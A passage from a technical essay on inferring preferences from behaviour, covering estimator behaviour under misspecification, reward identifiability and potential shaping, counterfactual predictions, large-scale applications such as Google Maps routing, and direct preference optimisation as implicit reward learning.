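Most applications assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the transition probabilities in the data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. The owner who underestimates wear could behave the same way with a different belief and a different cost.

If the analyst already knows the reward, they can use observed choices to infer beliefs instead. An owner who replaces machines at the observed rates, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a replacement cost of 2.447, must believe the probability of wear is 0.2. Anderson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Few situations outside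 sport have such an obvious reward, so this approach is hard to apply when preferences are unknown.

### What each estimator converges to

Suppose the model is wrong and the analyst has unlimited data. Let $\pi^*$ be the true choice probabilities and $d(s)$ the share of observations in state $s$. The two-step estimator then converges to the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\,\log\Psi_\theta(\pi^*)(a|s)$$

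where $\Psi_\theta$ is one step of policy iteration, as in NPL. The estimator finds the reward that makes today's choices most sensible, given what the person will in fact do later. Full inverse planning replaces $\Psi_\theta(\pi^*)$ with $\pi_\theta$, the optimal policy for the trial reward. It requires later choices to be optimal under that reward as well.

If NPL converges, it still moves from the first answer to the second, or to another peak of the same likelihood. This is because the zero Jacobian property follows from the model's equations, so it holds even if they don't describe real people.

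Bugni and Ura (2016), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, show that the two-step estimator is no more robust to small errors in the model, even though it imposes less of the model. The errors they consider include a reward that omits a small quadratic term, a few people with different preferences, and people who don't quite maximise. They assume that the error shrinks as the sample grows. The resulting bias is then the same in large samples after any number of NPL rounds, so they recommend stopping after one.

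The two-step estimator and full inverse planning can give similar answers even when the model is badly wrong. For the owner who ignores the future, an analyst who knows that $c = 1.792$ but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 gets $R = 3.96$ from both methods, while the true value is 2.197. Using observed behaviour to value the future doesn't correct this error, because the analyst still gives the future too much weight.

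The estimators give different results when people's later behaviour is far from optimal. Suppose the owner decides when to replace good machines, but a caretaker looks after worn ones and replaces only 5 per cent of them each period, whatever the circumstances. The owner's costs are again 2.821 and 1.168. The analyst knows $c$ and estimates $R$ from the owner's choices. The result depends on what the owner expects the caretaker to do.

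| Owner's expectation | Good machines replaced | Two-step estimate of $R$ | After two NPL rounds | Full inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker will neglect worn machines | 14.7% | 2.665 | 2.303 | 2.293 |
| The caretaker will decide as the owner would | 10% | 3.082 | 2.826 | 2.821 |

In the first row, the owner replaces good machines early to keep them away from the caretaker. Full inverse planning can't represent this motive. It assumes that 49 per cent of worn machines would be replaced, so it attributes the early replacements to a low replacement cost. The two-step estimator uses the caretaker's actual behaviour, and its estimate is much closer to the true cost.

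The remaining error comes from the shock term, which is still based on softmax choice. For a replacement rate of 5 per cent, the formula adds an average shock of 0.199 in each period when the machine is worn, as if the caretaker replaced machines when circumstances made it attractive. The caretaker ignores circumstances, so the correct average is zero. Using zero for worn machines would give exactly 2.821.

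In the second row, the owner's expectation is wrong, and full inverse planning gives the right answer because it calculates value from the future the owner expects. The two-step estimator therefore handles odd behaviour better than full inverse planning when people correctly foresee their own later behaviour, but does worse when they wrongly expect to behave well.

### How bad can the error be?

Small mistakes about how people plan can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is zero only if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and they describe 0.5 as very large. They prove that if the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no one can guarantee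 an error below 0.5.

These worst-case results allow the reward to be any function. Such a reward can contain a large component that has no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but does at another. If that component has size 1,000, changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 can create an effect of size 10. The machine's two-parameter reward cannot contain such a component, and the same change moves $R$ by only 0.007. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward may avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

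They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is partly because their measure of error does not depend on the scale of rewards. Someone with a very slight preference for tea behaves almost exactly like someone with a very slight preference for coffee, but their rewards are opposites by this measure. A wrong assumption about the size of the shocks causes no error by this measure, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number.

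Instead of assuming an exact planning rule, the analyst can assume only that the person's behaviour is close to the best they could do. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, judge each candidate reward by how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best attainable under it. For an owner who starts with a good machine, with a discount factor of 0.9 and leaving out the shocks, this shortfall is 1.31 if the costs are 2.821 and 1.168, and 3.50 if they are 2.197 and 1.792. An analyst who is confident that the shortfall is at most 2 can rule out the second pair.

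This approach gives a set of rewards rather than a single estimate, and the set can be very large. If the only requirement is an upper limit on the loss, a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because all behaviour is equally good under it. The limit is also an assumption about how well people plan.

### Putting an imperfect planner inside the loop

Full inverse planning takes more computation, but it does not have to assume that people plan well. The analyst can replace the soft Bellman equation with any procedure that turns a reward into predicted choices, including one that makes mistakes.

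A naive owner with $b = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.9$ wrongly expects to be unbiased from tomorrow onwards. The owner's choices depend on the value of a policy they never follow, so that policy's CCPs never appear in the data. Abbring and colleagues note that their method doesn't readily extend to such people. Full inverse planning can handle them with one change to the nested fixed point algorithm. For each pair of trial costs, the analyst solves the soft Bellman equation with a discount factor of 0.9 to get the values the owner expects. The analyst then multiplies the discounted future value by 0.7 before applying the softmax rule to today's choices.

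For the usual replacement rates, this gives inferred costs of 2.647 and 1.342, almost the same as for an owner who foresees the bias. Being naive could matter much more for predicting whether the owner would sign a maintenance contract that commits them to future replacements.

CCP methods can also allow for mistaken beliefs or present bias, as long as the analyst specifies them and people correctly foresee their own behaviour. Full inverse planning is needed when people mispredict what they will do. For example, someone who plans only five periods ahead fails to account for the fact that next period they will plan over a new five-period horizon. Simulating such a planner takes only five sweeps of value iteration, compared with 1,375 for a fully forward-looking planner at a discount factor of 0.99.

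Bayesian theory of mind, an approach from cognitive science, infers a person's beliefs and goals together by inverting a model of how that person plans. In inverse reinforcement learning, Owain Evans and colleagues add detail to the behavioural model by hand to make it more realistic, while other researchers try to learn the model from data, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

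Learning the planner from data raises the problem of the five owners again, because different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a general preference for simple explanations does not solve this. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, an analyst who looks for the simplest combination can't reliably recover both the reward and the planner from a single data set. Evidence about the planner has to come from elsewhere, such as a survey of what owners believe about wear or an experiment that changes only future payoffs.

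## Do the recovered preferences hold in a changed environment?

Even if the machine's owner plans exactly as the model assumes, and the analyst knows the discount factor and transition probabilities, the observed choices do not determine the reward. Every reward that fits the choices predicts the owner's behaviour equally well while nothing changes, but two such rewards can predict opposite behaviour once the machine or its price changes.

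### More rewards than frequencies

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In the machine example, there are four rewards but only two replacement rates to infer them from.

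The free numbers are the levels $h(s)$ in potential shaping, which replaces the reward $r$ by

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$$

To prove that this leaves behaviour unchanged, try $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + h(s)$ as the new soft Q. Adding $h(s)$ to the value of every action in a state raises the log-sum-exp there by $h(s)$, so the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

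$$r(s,a) + h(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[V(s')+h(s')\big] = Q(s,a)+h(s)$$

The guess therefore solves the equation, which has only one solution. Since $h(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it cancels in the softmax rule.

No other change to the reward leaves behaviour the same. Any reward that produces the policy $\pi$ satisfies $r = \log\pi + V - \beta E[V(s')]$, so two such rewards differ only by a shaping term, with $h$ equal to the difference between their value functions.

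Setting $V=0$ gives the log-policy reward, $\log\pi(a|s)$. Its soft Q is also $\log\pi(a|s)$, and the log-sum-exp of this over actions is $\log 1 = 0$, so the continuation value is zero everywhere. An agent with this reward therefore wouldn't care which state came next. This is true for any transitions and any discount factor, so the log-policy reward predicts that people will keep behaving as they do now, however much the dynamics change.

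### When good machines stop wearing out

Suppose an improved part stops good machines from wearing out. Keeping and replacing a good machine now both lead to a good machine, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the true costs, keeping is better by 2.821, and the owner replaces good machines at a rate of $1/(1+e^{2.821}) = 0.056$. Under the log-policy reward, keeping is better by only 2.197, and the predicted rate stays at 0.10. This prediction is too high because the owner used to replace some good machines to avoid wear, and the log-policy reward represents that motive as a milder dislike of replacement.

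The table adds a third reward, from an analyst who assumes that keeping a machine costs nothing in either state. All three rewards fit the original rates of 0.10 and 0.40 exactly.

| Reward | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | Predicted rates without wear (good; worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 0 | −2.821 | −1.168 | −2.821 | 0.056; 0.627 |
| Log of the policy | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.511 | −0.916 | 0.100; 0.400 |
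| Keeping assumed free | 0 | −1.865 | 0 | 0.258 | 0.134; 0.254 |

The real owner would replace more worn machines than before, because a new machine now stays good. Under the third reward, both changes go in the wrong direction.

Full inverse planning can't distinguish these rewards either. The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so all three have the same likelihood. If the analyst left all four rewards free, the search would stop at one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, depending on where it started.

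Analysts may not notice this because they usually restrict the reward to a few features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that maximum-entropy methods find only a class of equivalent rewards unless the reward has a restricted form, such as a linear one. With the two features $R$ and $c$, the machine example has a single solution. Allowing the replacement cost to differ between good and worn machines would bring back a line of solutions. With a neural-network reward, the starting weights and any penalty on the reward may determine which solution is found, without the analyst choosing it.

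### Fixing the reward by assumption

An anchor action has a known reward in every state, which supplies the one missing number per state. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this in 2002, and Kang gives a proof. Uniqueness also follows from a short argument. If two rewards fit the data and agree on the anchor $a^*$, the shaping term between them must satisfy $h(s) = \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a^*)h(s')$ in every state. The largest absolute value of $h$ is then at most $\beta$ times itself, and since $\beta < 1$, $h$ is zero everywhere.

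The same argument works if the analyst knows a weighted average of the rewards in each state, as in the constraints of van der Laan and colleagues. One version sets the unweighted average over actions to zero. This would be false for the machine, because the true averages are −1.41 when it is good and −1.99 when it is worn.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". An anchor can accommodate any observed behaviour, so a wrong one can fit the data perfectly and go undetected. In the third row of the table, the analyst's anchor leaves out the cost of running a worn machine. The model can then fit the owner's replacements only by making it rewarding to replace worn machines.

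The predictions go wrong when the errors in the rewards vary between states. If the analyst set the reward for replacement to zero in both states, every inferred reward would be 2.821 too high, but the predictions for a machine that doesn't wear out would still be correct. The analyst can therefore answer this question by assuming that replacement costs the same in both states, without knowing the cost.

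Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how predictions can fail in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. The analyst has to restrict the entry cost, the fixed cost of operating or the scrap value a firm recovers on leaving, and usually sets one of them to zero because data on them are scarce. Wrongly setting fixed costs to zero makes operating look too profitable, so the model can match observed entry and exit only by overestimating entry costs and scrap values. It then greatly overpredicts how much entry and exit would result from a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. If scrap values are wrongly set to zero instead, the predicted effect of the subsidy may have the wrong sign.

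A parametric reward is another way to restore uniqueness. Kalouptsidi and colleagues considered published studies that predict the effects of a change in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions. Such predictions are not unique without a parametric reward, but most are unique under the parametric forms the studies used, provided those forms are correct.

The state-only reward that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on can't fit the choices of the machine's owner. Such a reward would have to be the same for keeping and replacing the machine in each state, but this requires two different values of $V(\text{good})-V(\text{worn})$, −4.88 when the machine is good and −0.45 when it is worn.

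### Observing a second environment

Instead of assuming part of the reward, the analyst can observe the same person, or people with the same reward, in a different environment. In the original environment,

$$r(\text{good},\text{keep})-r(\text{good},\text{replace}) = 2.197 + 0.45\,\big[V(\text{good})-V(\text{worn})\big]$$

If the analyst then sees the owner replace 5.6 per cent of good machines after wear stops, the left-hand side must be 2.821 and the difference in value 1.386. The analyst can then recover all four rewards, up to a common constant, and finds that replacement costs the same in both states instead of having to assume it.

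Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Let $P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ be the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if

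$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P_{a_1}^1 & I-\beta_2P_{a_1}^2 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\beta_1P_{a_{|A|}}^1 & I-\beta_2P_{a_{|A|}}^2 \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

The first block of columns generates all the shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged in the first environment, and the second block does the same for the second environment. A reward remains ambiguous only if some shaping term belongs to both sets. Constants always belong to both, so the required rank is one less than the number of columns. The machine with and without wear gives the required rank of 3. Two owners with the same costs but different discount factors would also be enough.

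Even when the condition holds, the answer may be imprecise. If wear stops entirely, an error in the measured log-odds for good machines produces an error 2.2 times as large in the estimated difference in value. If the probability of wear falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, the resulting error is 22 times as large. Small random errors in the estimated transition matrices can also make the rank look higher than it is, because they tend to remove exact relationships between columns. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which compares the matrix's distance from losing rank with the error in the transitions.

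In simulations, the rank condition held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-state grid where the agent's moves were noisier in one environment than in the other.

Observing choices in any number of environments is not enough to recover preferences fully if the state includes something that evolves independently of the person's actions and of the other state variables, such as the weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days to every action never changes a choice, so choices can't reveal how much someone likes sunshine. Economic models often contain variables of this kind, such as demand or stock prices.

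Behaviour may still be predictable in such cases. Two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if every shaping term they leave undetermined also leaves behaviour in the third unchanged. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity fluctuates randomly. Observing firms at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, far short of the 799 needed for a unique reward. Yet every reward that fitted behaviour at both levels gave the correct policy at a third, 15 times as volatile as the higher of the two. When they also restricted the reward to three known features, it became unique. In a grid where the wind's direction varied between environments, four environments were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of wind.

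Observing behaviour as a deadline approaches can replace observing it in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows the payoff at the end, the change in behaviour as the end approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. Every state must be reachable in the same number of steps, and the actions must affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose the owner will close the workshop after this period and the machine will then be worthless. The owner now considers only the immediate reward and replaces 5.6 per cent of good machines and 16.1 per cent of worn ones, so the analyst can calculate the differences in immediate reward directly from these rates.

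### Predictions that need no unique reward

Some changes have the same predicted effect under every reward function that fits the data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues classify these counterfactuals, building on earlier work by several economists. The simplest case is adding a known amount to some of the rewards. If two reward functions differ by a shaping term, they still differ by that term after the analyst adds the same amounts to both, so they still predict the same behaviour. The table compares a tax of 1 on every replacement with a subsidy that halves the reward or cost of replacement.

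| Reward | Rates after a tax of 1 (good; worn) | Rates after halving (good; worn) |
|---|---|---|
| True costs | 0.045; 0.245 | 0.265; 0.632 |
| Log of the policy | 0.045; 0.245 | 0.259; 0.510 |
| Keeping assumed free | 0.045; 0.245 | 0.239; 0.421 |

The rewards give different predictions for the subsidy because it halves the replacement cost, which is unknown. Even the constant that was harmless before matters here, because an analyst who had set the replacement cost to zero would predict that halving it has no effect. To predict the effect of the tax, the analyst must know its size in the same units as the shocks, which usually requires evidence of how people respond to money.

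Removing an action is also safe, as long as the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same. If the owner could no longer replace good machines, the replacement rate for worn ones would fall from 40 to 37.5 per cent under all three rewards. The effect of adding an action is predictable if its reward is a weighted average of the existing actions' rewards, with known weights. Changing the transition probabilities or giving one group of people the rewards of another is safe only in special cases. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the analyst can check any particular case from the transition data.

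All the rewards that fit the data predict the same response to the tax, so the analyst can predict that response without knowing which reward is right, but can't use it to work out which one is. The same is true of any other change for which these rewards all predict the same response.

Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that a unique prediction of behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a unique prediction of welfare. For example, an analyst might know all of someone's preferences except how much they like sunshine. The analyst could then predict how that person would behave after moving to a rainier town, but not whether they would be happier there.

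The log-policy reward gave the right difference in value between two replacement policies earlier, but such comparisons are safe only with the original transitions and discount factor. If wear stops, replacing a worn machine once beats never replacing it by 8.86 under the true costs, but by only 3.24 under the log-policy reward. Both figures leave out the shocks.

When the prediction is not unique, the analyst can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for computing this range in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, and mild assumptions about the reward can narrow it. For the machine, if we assume only that a good machine is worth at least as much to the owner as a worn one, the replacement rate for good machines won't rise above 10 per cent when wear stops. If the difference in value is also at most 3, the rate must lie between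 2.8 and 10 per cent.

### Tests of transferred rewards

Rawat and Rust describe a simulated test of transfer in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy learned by generative adversarial imitation failed completely. But the researchers were able to use the reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to train a new policy in the changed environment, and the robot learned to crawl.

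Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined Paul Scott's model of how American landowners choose between crops and other uses. Scott had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They used the resale price of farmland as a measure of $V$, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal, and rejected Scott's restrictions on those costs. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax. The test depends on resale prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owner.

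A more direct test compares predictions with what people do after a real change. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006, using a Mexican programme that paid families to send their children to school and started in randomly chosen villages. They estimated a model of schooling and fertility without data from after the payments began, and its predicted effects tracked the experimental results. This is good evidence that such models can predict the response to an untried policy. However, paying for school attendance is close to adding a known amount to the reward of one action, so the test gives little evidence about whether the inferred reward would also predict behaviour correctly if the dynamics changed.

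## What does this mean for learning preferences at scale?

In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, the researchers kept the planning and found ways to reduce its computation, even though CCP methods seem ideal for records of millions of people's choices. Such records contain plenty of data for estimating choice probabilities, and CCP methods avoid repeated planning, which looks far too computationally demanding at that scale.

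### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) infers route preferences from 110 million trips. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The world's road network has about 200 million segments. Rewards are zero or negative and are not discounted, and the process ends at the driver's destination.

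Choice probabilities are hard to use here because whether a driver turns left depends on where they are going. A table of CCPs would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries, one for every combination of segment and destination. Even if each trip crossed 200 segments, the recorded trips would cover only about one combination in two million. A segment's reward, however, is the same for all destinations, so Barnes and colleagues avoided methods that learn a policy or a Q-function, including IQ-Learn. A reward is also easier to use afterwards because Google can score every segment once and find the best route with a fast graph search, whereas it would have to evaluate a learned policy at every step of every requested route.

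Planning is unusually cheap on a road network. Each turn leads to one known segment, and a segment typically offers fewer than ten turns, so one sweep of value iteration over the whole world takes less than 2 billion operations. But each destination is a separate planning problem, and information about the destination spreads by only one segment per sweep. Barnes and colleagues shorten this calculation with a method they call receding horizon inverse planning. For each recorded trip, the computer takes four steps:

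1. Find the total reward of the best route from each segment to the destination, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding shortest paths.
2. Take these totals as starting values $v^{(0)}$ and apply the soft Bellman equation $H$ times:

$$v^{(h)}(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big[r(s,a) + v^{(h-1)}(s')\big]$$

3. Assume that the driver follows the softmax rule for the next $H$ turns and the best route after that.
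4. For each turn in the trip, compare the segments the model predicts after the driver's actual turn with those it predicts on average over all possible turns, and adjust the reward to make the actual turn more likely.

The adjustment in step 4 has the same form as the gradient that full inverse planning and the CCP methods share. The methods differ in how they predict the rest of the trip. A two-step estimator would use recorded behaviour, while this method uses a planner that needs little compute.

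The horizon $H$ controls how far ahead the model accounts for the driver's choices. Suppose turning left leads to a single route with a total reward of −10, while turning right leads to a second junction with two such routes. With $H=1$, both turns are worth −10, so each has a probability of 1/2. With $H=2$, turning right is worth $-10+\log 2$ because the driver can still choose at the second junction, so the probability of turning right rises to 2/3. An infinite horizon gives maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

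A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan this way, considering many routes nearby and simplifying beyond that. The evidence for this is thin. In tests on nine metropolitan areas with the same reward model, the finite-horizon method predicted the driver's exact route in 50.3 per cent of car trips, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues also used a significance threshold of 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. The gain in speed and stability is a better reason to use a finite horizon. Without discounting, the maximum-entropy method adds up the weights of infinitely many looping routes, and the sum may not converge when rewards are close to zero.

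Barnes and colleagues report that route quality improved by 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for two-wheelers, compared with a rule that combines travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. Worldwide, the share of car trips matched exactly rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. For two-wheelers, which they tested only in the nine areas, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. Much of the improvement came from a larger reward model. In the nine areas, the same planning method matched 45.5 per cent of car trips with a linear reward and 50.3 per cent with a neural network plus a separate parameter for every connection in the road network. The largest model had 360 million parameters.

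Those parameters reflect more than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model compensated with a large positive reward for that road. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, so their choices may partly reflect routes that Google had suggested.

### Serialised fiction and taxi trips

Readers of serialised fiction decide whether to pay for the next episode, wait until it becomes free, or give up on the series. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied these decisions using 15 months of reading and payment data from one platform. The text of the episodes is part of the state, so counting choices in each state is impossible. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps policy optimisation in an inner loop, and extended it to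 readers whose tastes differ in ways the data do not show.

Giving up serves as the anchor action. As Rawat and Rust explain, it has a reward of zero and leads to a final state with a value of zero. This brings the adversarial method very close to Hotz and Miller's. At an exact solution, the discriminator's score $g(s,a)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$ equals $\log\pi(a|s)$. For giving up, $g$ and $h(s')$ are both zero, so $h(s)=-\log\pi(\text{exit}|s)$. If reading leads to a known next state $s'$, its reward is therefore

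$$g(s,\text{read}) = \log\frac{\pi(\text{read}|s)}{\pi(\text{exit}|s)} + \beta\log\pi(\text{exit}|s')$$

Hotz and Miller's formula for a terminal action gives the same result. An analyst with good estimates of each reader type's choice probabilities could therefore calculate the reward without adversarial training.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of readers pay for the next episode, 5 per cent give up, and the discount factor is 0.9. If 10 per cent give up after that episode, the reward for reading it is 0.41. If only 2 per cent do, the reward is −1.04. Readers pay equally often in both cases, but in the second case they put up with the episode to reach the ones that follow.

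Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, one that tends to pay and one that tends to wait, which together account for most reading and nearly all purchases. According to their model, a platform can earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This success is much better evidence for the model than a good fit to past choices, at least for changes like the one tested.

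Zhao and Liang applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to taxi trips in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust think it worked because road networks have deterministic transitions and the aim was only to match observed routes. Liang and colleagues later made a model of this kind easier to interpret by fitting a multinomial logit to its predicted choice probabilities. Unless such a logit includes discounted features, its coefficients mix what people like now with what they expect to gain later.

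None of these applications used CCPs in place of planning. GenPQR and GLADIUS could in principle handle states as complicated as the text of an episode, but the accuracy figures given earlier for both come from simulated problems. Those figures are little evidence of how well the methods would work with mixed populations and unreliable records.

### Direct preference optimisation

Writing text is also a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process with known, deterministic transitions and a missing reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so no method can list all the states.

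Developers often infer the missing reward from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that they prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the softmax rule for a single choice between two actions, with no future to plan for. In the standard procedure, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

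$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

The second term penalises moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the same language model, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The best policy is again a softmax, now weighted by the reference model:

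$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios directly into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model to make people's preferences as likely as possible.

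Suppose people prefer one response to another three times out of four, and $\tau=0.1$. The rewards must then differ by $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, so the log-ratios must differ by 10.99. To fit this comparison exactly, training has to raise the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's to about 59,000 times its value under the reference model.

The implicit reward has the same structure as Hotz and Miller's inversion. If $\tau=1$ and the reference model gives all responses equal probability, the formula reduces to $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y|x)+V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the log-sum-exp of the rewards. This is exactly their identity for a single choice with no future. In both, the logarithm of a probability gives the value of an action up to an additive constant that we can't learn from choices in that state. We can therefore use DPO to infer which of two answers to a question people prefer,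 but not whether they would rather have a good answer to one question or to another.

Hotz and Miller's probabilities describe the people whose preferences the analyst wants to infer. In DPO, the probabilities are the language model's, and training changes them until the rewards they imply fit the comparisons. These rewards depend on how probable a response is relative to the reference model, so a response that is common under the trained model has a low implicit reward if it was even more common under the reference model.

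### A language model's logits as a soft Q

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, although a language model produces it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same training rule for individual tokens. With no discounting, the soft Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)+V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $V$ is zero once the response ends. Since $\tau\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$,

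$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

When we add this up over a response, each $V$ in the middle cancels, so the total reward is the sum of the log-ratios plus the value of the prompt, $V(s_0)$, which is the same for both responses in a comparison. The cancellation is exact for every response, whereas in most planning problems future values cancel only on average because the next state is random.

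The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term. For example, suppose $\tau=1$, a response has two tokens, each either A or B, and the reference model gives each letter a probability of 1/2 at each position. People give a reward of 1 to the complete response AA and 0 to every other response.

| Response | True reward for each token | Implicit reward for each token | Implicit total |
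|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0; 1 | 0.263; 0.380 | 0.643 |
| AB | 0; 0 | 0.263; −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA or BB | 0; 0 | −0.357; 0 | −0.357 |

Every implicit total is 0.357 below the true one, so comparisons between responses are correct. But the first A gets some implicit reward for keeping AA possible, although nobody valued that token in itself.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens, are always the soft Q-values for some reward function. The same is true of any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the result is not evidence that a language model plans or wants anything.

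Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a summary about a job offer by changing the salary from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed for the incorrect words and hardly changed for the others, even though the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. This result is encouraging but rests on a few examples.

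For a fixed prompt, the response with the highest probability under the trained model also has the highest reward after the penalty, so searching for likely responses amounts to searching for good ones. In their second test, Rafailov and colleagues kept the five most promising partial summaries at each step instead of one. This raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-preferred ones by 10 to 15 per cent. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation, in which the search exploits errors in the learned reward.

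Preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. A response's implicit reward is proportional to the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Averaged over responses from the reference model, this log-ratio is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so the implicit reward of those responses tends to fall, even as their lead over the rejected ones grows. Only differences in implicit reward between responses to the same prompt are informative.

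The implicit reward may also depend too much on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the implicit reward of another. The formula for this change includes the dot product of two vectors, one for a token in each response. Each vector is the token's one-hot encoding minus the model's predicted probabilities, so the product includes a term that equals 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if they differ. Learning that people like one response may therefore change the reward of a paraphrase less than that of a response with the same words.

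Some researchers use a small trained model to steer a larger one by multiplying the larger model's token probabilities by a power of the small model's ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues show that this amounts to adding the small model's implicit rewards. But those rewards include $V(s')$, which depends on how the small model would continue the text, so the adjustment is only approximate if the larger model would continue it differently.

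### Choosing an estimator

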